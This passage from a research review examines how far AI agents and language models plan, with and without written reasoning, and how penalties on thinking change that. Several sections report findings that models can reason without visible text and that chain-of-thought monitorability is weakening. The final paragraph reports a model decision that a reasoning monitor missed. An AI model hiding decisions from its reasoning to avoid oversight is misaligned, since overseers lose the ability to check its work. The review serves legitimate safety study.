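To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent. They also made the plan extension kernels 1.4 times stronger, which kept longer routes from fading. The network then solved a level on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They found the same kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

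The algorithm also makes planning feasible for such a small network. It extends every route on the board at the same time, from both ends, instead of listing sequences of moves, so the number of rounds it needs grows roughly with the length of the route. It can miss solutions that a full search would find, but the first step of the argument about compute, that long-horizon planning requires a lot of it, is much weaker for problems that a network can lay out in space like this.

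Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a learned optimiser and argue that it settles whether such agents can exist. They also point out a small difference between what it was rewarded for and what it computes. The training reward falls with every step, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The network normally picks short routes because they connect first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one.

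However, the network lacks the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects. Its kernels are specialised for moving boxes around a grid, so it could not use them to plan a delivery or a chess game. Its goal comes from the targets on the current board and lasts only until the level ends, so the network is very little evidence that training produces lasting goals, though it is good evidence that training can produce planning.

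### What limits planning depth

Planning can take little compute, but recent experiments suggest that errors in what an agent has learned often limit its planning horizon before compute does.

*HaM-World* describes an agent that controls simulated robots using a learned model of how they move. Before each action, it samples 128 sequences of actions, predicts their results with the model, and samples new sequences close to the best ones. After six rounds it carries out the first action of its plan and starts again. It normally looks six steps ahead. The researchers changed only how far ahead it looks and left the trained networks as they were.

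| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best depth tested | Score at best depth | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead took between 3.2 and 4.6 times as long as planning six steps ahead, and gave a worse score on three of the four tasks. The model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so its errors accumulate. On the finger task, its prediction error was 16 times larger after 20 steps than after three. On the three tasks where the score was worse, planning further ahead would not have been worthwhile even if the extra computation had taken no time.

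Model error may explain only part of the loss at 20 steps. The planner sampled the same number of sequences at every depth, so it searched a much smaller fraction of the possible 20-action sequences than of the six-action ones. Sampling more sequences at 20 steps would show how much of the loss came from each cause.

A developer can push back the limit set by a poor model by training a better one. Barak and Edelman described a different limit, arguing that the world itself becomes unpredictable, which no amount of training can change.

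A planner can also fail to reach distant goals because it scores predicted outcomes badly. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied an agent that moves between two rooms joined by a door. The agent predicts 25 steps ahead and prefers plans whose final predicted state is close to the goal, measured by the distance between the network's internal representations of the two states. It reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of those 100 steps away.

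The fault was in the measure of distance rather than the model, whose predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon. Measured distance rose with true distance over short ranges, then levelled off, and fell at long range. An agent far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving further away.

Singh replaced this measure with a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two views were. Without any change to the model, the agent then reached 98 per cent of goals at both distances. The new measure also accounted for the wall, scoring points in different rooms about 24 per cent higher than equally distant points in the same room. The old measure scored them slightly lower.

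The planner still simulated only 25 steps ahead, but it could reach goals four times as far away because it used the learned estimate to identify which nearby states lay on the way.

The repair worked less well on the network that the model's original developers released. The learned estimate raised success at 100 steps from 14 to only 34 per cent, while a simpler measure based on the agent's position raised it to 70 per cent. That network's predictions were less accurate, and the learned estimate became unreliable when it had to score imagined states unlike the real ones. Singh tested only one simple environment, with a single training run for each network, so it is unclear how often a bad objective limits planners elsewhere.

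## How far ahead language models plan, with and without written reasoning

The Sokoban network keeps an internal map of the board and extends its plans across that map. Language models have no such map built in, and most have no separate search procedure. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they have to plan either inside their forward passes or in the text they write.

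### Sequential steps and the price of writing

A 50-layer model can carry out a chain of roughly 50 steps in one forward pass. Planning a route uses up these steps, because a delivery robot can't look up what lies beyond a bridge until it knows which bridge the street leads to.

Once the model has written the name of the bridge, the next pass can start from it with all 50 layers available again, so 200 tokens of written reasoning allow a chain of about 10,000 steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into language, where people can read it.

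Customers usually pay by the token. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the robot needs ten tokens to write down and judge one sequence of turns. Writing out a single 200-token plan costs 0.2 cents. With five options at each junction, writing out every five-turn sequence costs 31 cents, and every ten-turn sequence about $980. Even with written reasoning, a model must guess well which few plans to write down.

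### Finding a path in one forward pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead models can plan before they write anything. Their task is like a map on which several roads lead out of a depot and never meet again, each passing through the same number of places. The model receives a list of which places are neighbours and the name of the place at the end of one road, and must name the first place on that road. All the roads look alike near the depot, so the model can find the right one only by tracing its whole length. The number of places on each road sets the planning depth.

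Xu and colleagues trained each model on roads of a single length and gave it only the correct answers to learn from. They used a lenient standard, counting a depth as solved if the model did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of roads.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
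| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with written reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled more roads much better than longer ones. Qwen 2.5-7B solved ten roads of three places each, where the small transformer failed, but it could not solve roads of four places, however few there were. Models that learned to write out the route, working back from the address, solved roads of 20 places, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

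Several results suggest that the models did not fail for lack of layers. Adding layers to the small transformer did not help. Language models trained on five-step roads could handle roads of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The larger models could evidently carry out an eight-step calculation but did not learn it from eight-step problems. Saparov and colleagues had earlier found that even small transformers can learn to plan at least 15 steps in one pass if their training mixes short problems with long ones. In principle, a network could plan much further by joining short stretches of road in parallel. If each layer doubled the length of the stretches, seven layers would cover 128 steps.

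Xu and colleagues attribute the ceiling mainly to the training signal. With five roads, a model that can trace two steps of a five-step road must still guess among all five, so it scores no better than a model that can't trace anything. Gradient descent therefore doesn't strengthen the partial ability, a problem Hubinger and colleagues had warned of in 2019. The course of training fits this explanation, since models first learned to name any place next to the depot, and then either found the complete method or, in the small transformer's case, memorised the training maps.

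Models are also somewhat limited in how far they can apply the method once they have learned it. On roads longer than those it had trained on, 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were places further along the correct road. It seems to have worked backwards from the address and stopped before it reached the depot.

A model can also learn the method in writing and then use it without writing. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the text. With two roads, the model then planned six steps in one pass, twice the depth it had reached without this training. This is stored planning, and it suggests that written reasoning could teach later models to plan without writing out their steps. However, the method did not fully extend to maps with more roads.

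### Choosing a word to fit a later one

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting ordinary text, which contains small planning problems. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before writing it. When the researchers changed that representation, the model ended its line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

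*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds on this finding to define planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and the same representation must cause it to produce earlier words that suit the later one. Being able to predict the later word from the network's activity isn't enough, because researchers could do that for a model that recites 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan.

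One study tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose correctly. The 14-billion model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of these failures. On a similar task, smaller models correctly worked out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

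Hanna and Ameisen then looked inside the models and found patterns of activity, called features, that represented "accountant" before the model had written the article. Switching these features off made the model less likely to write "an". In examples the models had got wrong, making the features five times stronger made "an" much more likely. This worked even in models with four and eight billion parameters, so these smaller models already had part of the mechanism. The models were much weaker at planning a whole line of verse. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often settled on a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

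In the article task, models plan only a word or two ahead, and nothing in the results suggests that they compare several possible nouns. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models can plan a long task. It is more interesting as evidence about where planning comes from, because training to predict text apparently produces some planning without any reward for distant outcomes, and more in larger models.

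### Newer models do more without writing

GPT-5.4's successors can do much more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks, with instructions to answer immediately. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, in which each lookup depends on the one before, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63 per cent on the same set. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scores rose from 34 to 78 per cent on chess puzzles and from 37 to 70 per cent on the Tower of London, a standard psychological test of planning. Sudoku scores rose only from 25 to 31 per cent.

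The lookups resemble the road problems, because tracing a road back from the address is also a chain of lookups. The comparison isn't exact, since a model given the road problem must also work out that it should start at the address. Still, Astra's result makes it hard to treat seven steps as a general limit on what a model can do without written reasoning.

The same analysis estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5 was three minutes. The Astra estimate is rough because the model got almost everything right on ten of the task sets, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it fails. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate would be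 two and a half hours without these sets. For success four times in five, it is about a minute and a half with the imaginary sets included.

These also measure task length, not planning depth. A problem may take a person 40 minutes because it needs a lot of arithmetic, some of which a network can do in parallel, or because the person has to rediscover a trick that the network has memorized.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, has found the same trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技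 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without written working, Astra solved competition mathematics problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that take them about six minutes.

Part of the improvement comes from better training on ordinary text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when the base model (the model before any further training) has lower perplexity, meaning it is less uncertain about the next token. OpenAI also found that some changes to a network's design help.

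Looping may be one such change. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, Astra can carry out more sequential steps per token than its number of layers suggests, which weakens Vendrov's argument against inner search. Running the whole stack of layers three times still takes about three times the compute, but the extra steps produce no text for anyone to read.

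Another experiment in the September analysis suggests that the number of sequential steps isn't the only limit. Adding 500 filler tokens that only counted up from one to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77 per cent to about 89. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the network more capacity for parallel computation. Without them, that capacity was apparently too limited for these problems. The numbers don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, because a model processes its prompt in parallel.

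### Search trees in written reasoning

When models do write out their reasoning, researchers can check how far ahead it goes. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against each other on the same 4 by 9 board that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. They analysed 9,696 pieces of reasoning from the 14 models whose reasoning they could read in full.

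Another model, GPT-5, read each piece, listed every move the player had explicitly considered, and arranged the moves in a tree. Each move was followed by the replies the player expected from its opponent, then the player's answers, and so on. Chen and colleagues compared a sample of the trees with ones that people had drawn up by hand, and the two sets matched closely.

The search trees in the models' written reasoning were shallow. Their average depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves across models, counting both players' moves, compared with estimates of four to six for people. Researchers inferred people's search from the moves they played but took the models' search from what they wrote, and a model may look further ahead than it writes. Models that searched more won more games. GPT-OSS-120B produced larger trees and won more often when the researchers set it to a higher level of effort,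 so the extra reasoning probably helped. But the benefit came from considering more candidate moves. Among models that considered equally many, those that searched deeper did not win significantly more often.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. They used a formula that scores a position by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, and compared different ways of applying it. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 2, which the best reply reduces to 1. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, while a myopic player, who scores only the position right after each move, picks A.

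The myopic rule predicted every language model's moves better than the rule that used the whole tree. When only one rule was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times. Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed rule with an adjustable weight on the deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite in people.

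The researchers also edited the reasoning of three of the models and had each one choose again.

- Deleting only the final statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1 per cent of turns.
- Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed it in 32, 39 and 60 per cent of turns, depending on the model. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move instead changed it in about 1 per cent at most.
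- Restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move's immediate result brought the rate down to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent.
- Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move and that the text about later moves adds little. It is weaker evidence that the lookahead was useless. A paragraph about a move's immediate result may contain a conclusion, such as "this is safe", that the model reached by looking further ahead, and restoring the paragraph would restore that conclusion too. A model could also redo some of the lookahead without writing it down when it chooses again.

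The myopic rule also partly accounts for the future. Three pieces in a row are valuable only because a fourth may follow, so a player who has learned to value them is using planning stored in that learned value. The language models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the unused lookahead. Models may be bad at carrying values back through a long text. They may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead. Ignoring the predictions may also be the better choice if the predicted positions become less reliable with depth, as happened with the simulated robots that planned 20 steps ahead.

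The explanation most relevant to compute is that thinking takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to stop thinking about things that don't affect the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models lack this pressure, so text that contributes nothing can survive training. This almost reverses the usual argument that compute requirements limit planning, because here the lack of a penalty for thinking lets a model write deep plans without using them. The study didn't test this by changing the penalty, and it covered only one game.

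### Choosing actions one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is the wrong kind of procedure for long tasks. In their account, a language model agent at each step scores the available actions by how promising they look now and takes the best one. They call this a step-wise greedy policy and prove that it can do arbitrarily badly.

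In a counterexample with two actions, the robot scores turning left at 0.9 and turning right at 0.4. The left turn leads to a dead end with no possible reward, and the right turn leads to a street where the next action earns a million points. The greedy robot turns left and earns nothing. A similar environment can be built for any scores that rank one action above another, and the missed reward can be arbitrarily large.

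Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans and drops the rest, doesn't solve the problem. If it keeps three plans, three dead ends that score higher at first are enough to make it drop the right turn before the robot learns where that turn leads. Looking one step further ahead solves this case, because the robot sees the million points. But any fixed amount of lookahead fails if the reward comes a step later than the agent can see.

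The proof also allows scores that leave out later rewards. A robot whose learned scores already include later rewards would turn right without any lookahead, and the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays very well by scoring each move once. The theorem therefore shows that greedy choice fails with bad scores, but not that language models' scores are bad. Nor does it show that their reasoning is greedy, since a model can write "if I turn left, I'll reach a dead end" and then turn right.

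Wang and colleagues support the first of these points with experiments, in which models answer questions by following links between facts in a database. They guaranteed that a correct path existed and built traps into some questions, in the form of a first link that looked good and led nowhere useful. They compared greedy choice, beam search and a simple form of lookahead with their own method, FLARE, which works like this:

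1. The language model proposes a small number of actions.
2. A tree search simulates what would follow from each of them, by default three steps ahead.
3. The language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole.
4. The search uses these scores to update the values of the first actions.
5. The agent takes the best first action and then plans again from its new position.

| Method | Correct answers on the hardest question set | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
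|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The first step mattered most. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with the correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. Planning could also make up for a smaller model. LLaMA 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 percentage points in the sixth.

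FLARE uses more tokens on each decision, but it limits the number by having the model narrow down which actions to simulate. In one test, it used about 21,000 tokens with this narrowing and needed 61,000 to reach the same accuracy without it. Allowing more tokens barely improved greedy choice, because it could not use them to look ahead.

The results on simulated household tasks give less support to the paper's conclusion that long tasks require explicit planning at run time. The same kind of agent completed 77.8 per cent of the tasks with FLARE and 61.3 per cent without it. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned in writing before acting, completed 77.4 per cent. Training apparently gave the policy most of the benefit that FLARE gets from searching.

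### Whether compute, training or the task sets the limit

Compute clearly limits what a model can do in a single forward pass, because filler tokens and written reasoning help. But it doesn't seem to explain the limit Xu and colleagues found, since their models could carry out longer plans than they could discover. In the four-in-a-row games, the models used compute to write down deeper positions but then made little use of them. What training rewards may explain both results. Xu and colleagues' models got no credit for a partial plan, and a model trained only on whether its final answer is right gets no separate credit for using its lookahead well.

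The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the problem. The road maps have no landmarks, so a partial plan is useless, while a programmer who plans two steps of a five-step change can often run the code and learn something. Laidlaw and colleagues found that ordinary game benchmarks also give useful signals early on. Wang and colleagues deliberately put traps in their questions for models that plan only a short way ahead. Four-in-a-row may understate the problem, if most moves in games between language models depend on an immediate threat. The models tested were also fairly old by late 2026. Wang and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

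The claim that compute requirements will prevent planning depends more on whether models plan silently or in writing than on exactly how far ahead they plan. Silent planning happens within a forward pass and adds no compute to it, so a shallow silent plan is not evidence that compute limited the planning. As base models improve, they can do more silent planning without using extra compute per token. Written planning does require extra compute, and in these experiments agents that used more of it usually did better, provided they used it to compare more options or simulate what would follow.

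Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. OpenAI could train Astra on the road maps at one fixed length, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If Astra still stopped at around seven steps despite its success with lookups, the training signal would be the likely cause. Researchers could also train four-in-a-row players with a penalty for every token. If Chen and colleagues are right about the effect of such a penalty, the players would either stop writing lookahead they don't use or start using it to choose moves.

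## Experiments that charge agents for thinking

Researchers have used packing puzzles, a survival game, office tasks and mathematics to test agents that are penalized for thinking. These experiments come closest to testing the claim about compute directly, because the experimenter can increase the penalty and measure how much the agents still plan after training.

### How a price enters training

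The simplest way to charge an agent for compute is to subtract it from the reward:

reward = task success − price × compute used.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time. In an unfamiliar district, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time without written planning, 80 per cent with 100 tokens of planning, 90 per cent with 300 and 94 per cent with 1,000. Its average reward depends on the charge per token as follows.

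| Price per token | No planning | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −2.06 |

As the price rises, the best amount of planning falls from 1,000 tokens to 300, then 100, then none. Planning stops being worthwhile at a price of 0.002, when the first 100 tokens cost as much as the 20-percentage-point rise in success is worth. On a familiar street, 100 tokens might raise success only from 95 to 97 per cent, so planning there stops being worthwhile at 0.0002. At a price of 0.001, the robot should plan in the unfamiliar district and follow its rules everywhere else.

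Developers often penalize a language model for the length of its answer only when the answer is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer earns 1 minus its length times a penalty rate, and a wrong answer earns 0. Developers can also set a cap, which allows thinking without penalty up to a limit and none beyond it. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that lowers the cap as training goes on. A discount rate can also penalize thinking, if each step of thought counts as a step of time. At 1 per cent per step, ten steps of search before a reward reduce its value by about a tenth.

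Some developers of leading models already charge agents for thinking in one of these ways. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind Kimi K3 set a limit for each level of effort and penalised any run that went over it. For such models, the second step of the claim, that training charges for planning, is true because the developers chose to train them that way.

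### A game agent that decides when to stop searching

In *Dynamic Thinker* (2025), Kevin Wang trained an agent to choose how much to search before each move. He started from Thinker, a program whose network learns which branches of a search tree to explore but always takes a fixed number of search steps. He added an action that ends the search and penalized the agent for every search step.

The agent had to fill a knapsack with a 20-pound limit, choosing one item at a time from nine items of different weights and values. It scored 1 for packing the most valuable combination and somewhat less for a slightly worse one. In two other versions, only the best combination earned an extra 1 or 2 points. The table shows the average number of search steps per move after training.

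| Price per step | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 7.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.0005 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 0.002 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.008 | Not reported | 3.8 | 7.3 |

Without a bonus, the agent searched less as the penalty for searching rose. With a bonus of 1, it searched about as much with a penalty of 0.002 as with no penalty, presumably because a nearly correct answer was worth half as much as a correct one. It also learned where search mattered. With a bonus of 2, one bad choice at the start could lose the agent the bonus, and it often took the maximum of 20 search steps before choosing its first item. With no bonus and a penalty of 0.0005, it didn't search before choosing the first item and searched more later.

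A small penalty for searching even raised the agent's score. In the version with a bonus of 2, the agent earned 2.67 points with no penalty and 2.79 points, net of the penalty, when each search step was penalized by 0.0005. Wang had not expected this result, which suggests that the agent learned to use search better when it couldn't search without limit.

At the highest charge, however, the agent searched too little. With a bonus of 1 and a charge of 0.008, it earned 1.21 points per game, while a version of Thinker that always took nine steps earned 1.60 after being charged at the same rate. The agent would have scored higher with more search, but it did not learn the right amount in training. A drop in planning therefore does not always mean that the charge outweighed the benefit of planning.

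### Learning when to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied the same decision in language models that play games. Their rule is that an agent should make a new plan when

expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the current plan > token cost + delay + instability.

This is the value of computation with instability added. A robot that replans at every junction may set off for one bridge, then switch to another and turn back. In their model, this instability grows as the agent replans more often and as its plans get worse. Their games pause while the agent writes, so delay carried no penalty. Instability needs no explicit penalty because it lowers the score by itself.

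The experiments used two tasks. In one, the agent looks for a target in a network of linked points and can see only nearby points. The other is Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as making tools and collecting diamonds. At each step, the agent either writes a new plan or keeps the old one, then writes an action.

Before any training on the game Crafter, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the improvement over never planning. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. The best planning frequency varied, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network task with no plan, or a single plan at the start,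 than when it planned often.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same actions with the plans removed. Reinforcement learning followed this imitation stage.

| Training | Score without plans | Score when free to plan | Tokens when free to plan |
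|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score of the agent that had already learned to plan, and the agent used slightly fewer tokens. It also followed its plans for longer. As judged by another model, it completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16 per cent, and replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, up from 35 per cent. But reinforcement learning did not teach planning to an agent that had skipped the imitation stage. That agent wrote a great many plans and would have done better without them.

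These agents became more economical without being penalized for using tokens. Paglieri and colleagues at first penalized long responses, frequent planning and invalid actions, but removed the penalties because the agents often stopped planning altogether. That the agents stopped looks like what the claim about compute predicts, except that planning was worthwhile. They may have stopped because an agent plans badly at first. If early plans raise its success by one percentage point but incur a penalty equal to three, training will remove them before the agent can learn to make plans that would add twenty.

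In a separate test, Paglieri and colleagues charged agents 0.001 or 0.005 per token of planning. The agents planned less often and more briefly, and their scores barely changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their weights. Planning could also collapse for reasons unrelated to the charge. When the researchers let training move the model too far from its starting behaviour, it planned once at the beginning of each game and hardly ever again.

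### Agents with a budget

Office tasks are closer to what companies use agents for. Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests across simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Each run had a budget, such as 15 turns, and the agent saw how much was left at every turn. In AppWorld, the budget could limit turns, app calls or tokens, and they trained a separate agent for each type of budget.

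They compared eleven rules for rewarding the agents. The middle columns below show the reward for a success that uses half the budget and for one that uses one and a half times the budget. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each rule trailed the best rule in the share of tasks solved within budget.

| Rule | Half the budget | 1.5 times the budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
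| Reward success, ignore spending | 1 | 1 | Not reported |
| Stop the run at the budget | 1 | 0 | 7.6 |
| No reward over budget | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Reward of −1 over budget | 1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Steady charge from the first step | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Steady charge beyond the budget | 1 | 0.75 | 14.0 |
| S-shaped charge centred on the budget | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| Curved charge beyond the budget | 1 | 0.54 | 3.8 |
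| Success shrinks exponentially beyond the budget | 1 | 0.37 | 4.3 |
| Charge for overspending, adjusted in training | 1 | 0 to 1 | 7.5 |
| Adjusted charge plus a steady one beyond the budget | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.9 |

The weakest penalty did worst, probably because an agent that exceeded its compute budget and succeeded still kept most of its reward. Stopping a run at the budget also did worse than letting it finish and giving it no reward. Lamb and colleagues point out that an agent can learn from what it does after exceeding the budget only if the run continues.

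Even when told they had 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37 per cent of the AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model solved 19 per cent. After training with the better rules, both solved more tasks and used more of their budget on hard tasks than on easy ones. The larger agent also made about 1.9 app calls per turn when it had only ten turns, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when it had 32. An agent trained on success alone made about one call per turn whatever the budget.

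The improvement carried over to budgets that the agents had not trained on, including some outside the training range, to tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a general way to fit its effort to its budget. In some runs, the agent also planned in its written reasoning how to use its budget, so the limit on compute gave it something more to plan. However, the prompts advised agents to combine calls, and Lamb and colleagues did not test how much of the improvement came from that advice. Most comparisons also rest on a single training run.

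### Length penalties in reasoning models

A plain charge on every token can do real damage. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which a Llama model with one billion parameters answered school mathematics questions at a price of 0.005 per token. Its answers shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. But its average reward rose:

before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

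after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

The model did what it was rewarded for, but the penalty for each token was very high. If a million tokens cost $10, a penalty of 0.005 per token makes sense only for someone who values a correct answer at a fifth of a cent.

More careful penalties shorten reasoning considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalized a model for length only on problems it had mastered and had already solved more briefly. Its answers became 20 to 40 per cent shorter, and its accuracy stayed the same or improved. *LEASH* (2026) raises the penalty when answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short, which made reasoning 60 per cent shorter with competitive results. *Shorten After You’re Right* (2026) delays the penalty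 until accuracy is steadily improving, because an early penalty can stop a model from exploring. On logic problems, answers became 40 per cent shorter and performance rose by 14 points. If the explanation above for Paglieri and colleagues' first experiments is right, a similar delay might have preserved their agents' planning.

A uniform penalty on reasoning lowers accuracy most on hard problems. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), applying the same penalty to every reasoning step badly lowered scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A penalty aimed at unimportant steps cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 without lowering accuracy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews other methods that penalize each token more on easy questions than on hard ones. When models trained this way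 use more tokens on hard questions, that partly reflects the developer's choice of penalty.

The write-up *side effects of length penalty in rl*, by Luc Feron and a collaborator, examines in the most detail what models lose when penalised for length. They penalised only correct answers, and by at most 40 per cent of the reward in their main runs, so a short wrong answer never scored higher than a long correct one. The strongest compression left about 15 per cent of the original text. In the run they plotted, accuracy on AIME held up, though the model tried each problem only once.

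The penalised model took more shortcuts. The researchers asked both models to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one. The original model checked every word and was right 94 per cent of the time. The penalised model was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. It went back to checking each word when the researchers asked it to think step by step, which shows that it had kept the slower method but used it less often.

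### Where the planning went

An agent that writes less planning may have stopped planning, may be saving it for where it helps most, or may be planning within the forward pass instead. The evidence is strongest for selective planning. Wang's agent kept searching where a mistake would be serious, and the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained did more thinking on harder tasks. Agents can also stop planning, as the first experiments by Paglieri and colleagues show. But in those experiments, and under the highest penalty in Wang's puzzles, agents gave up thinking whose benefits would have outweighed the penalty.

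It is much harder to tell whether planning has moved inside the network. In Crafter, penalised agents wrote fewer plans and scored about the same, which fits at least three explanations. The later plans may have been useless, like the lookahead that language models wrote in four-in-a-row. The agents may have learned good strategies for the one game they played, which would be stored planning. Or they may still have compared possible futures without writing them down. Researchers could test these explanations by changing the game's rules after training, since stored strategies should then fail more often than planning. They could also look for plans inside the network and edit them, as Bush and colleagues did with an agent that plays Sokoban.

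Feron and his collaborator found a hint that a penalised model can make decisions that don't appear in its reasoning. They asked the model to move one function out of a larger piece of code and return all of the code. It often left out the later code, which needed no changes. When they rearranged the code so that a later part did need a change, the model's performance recovered completely. It had apparently worked out which parts mattered, but a second model that read its reasoning found no trace of the decision to leave code out.

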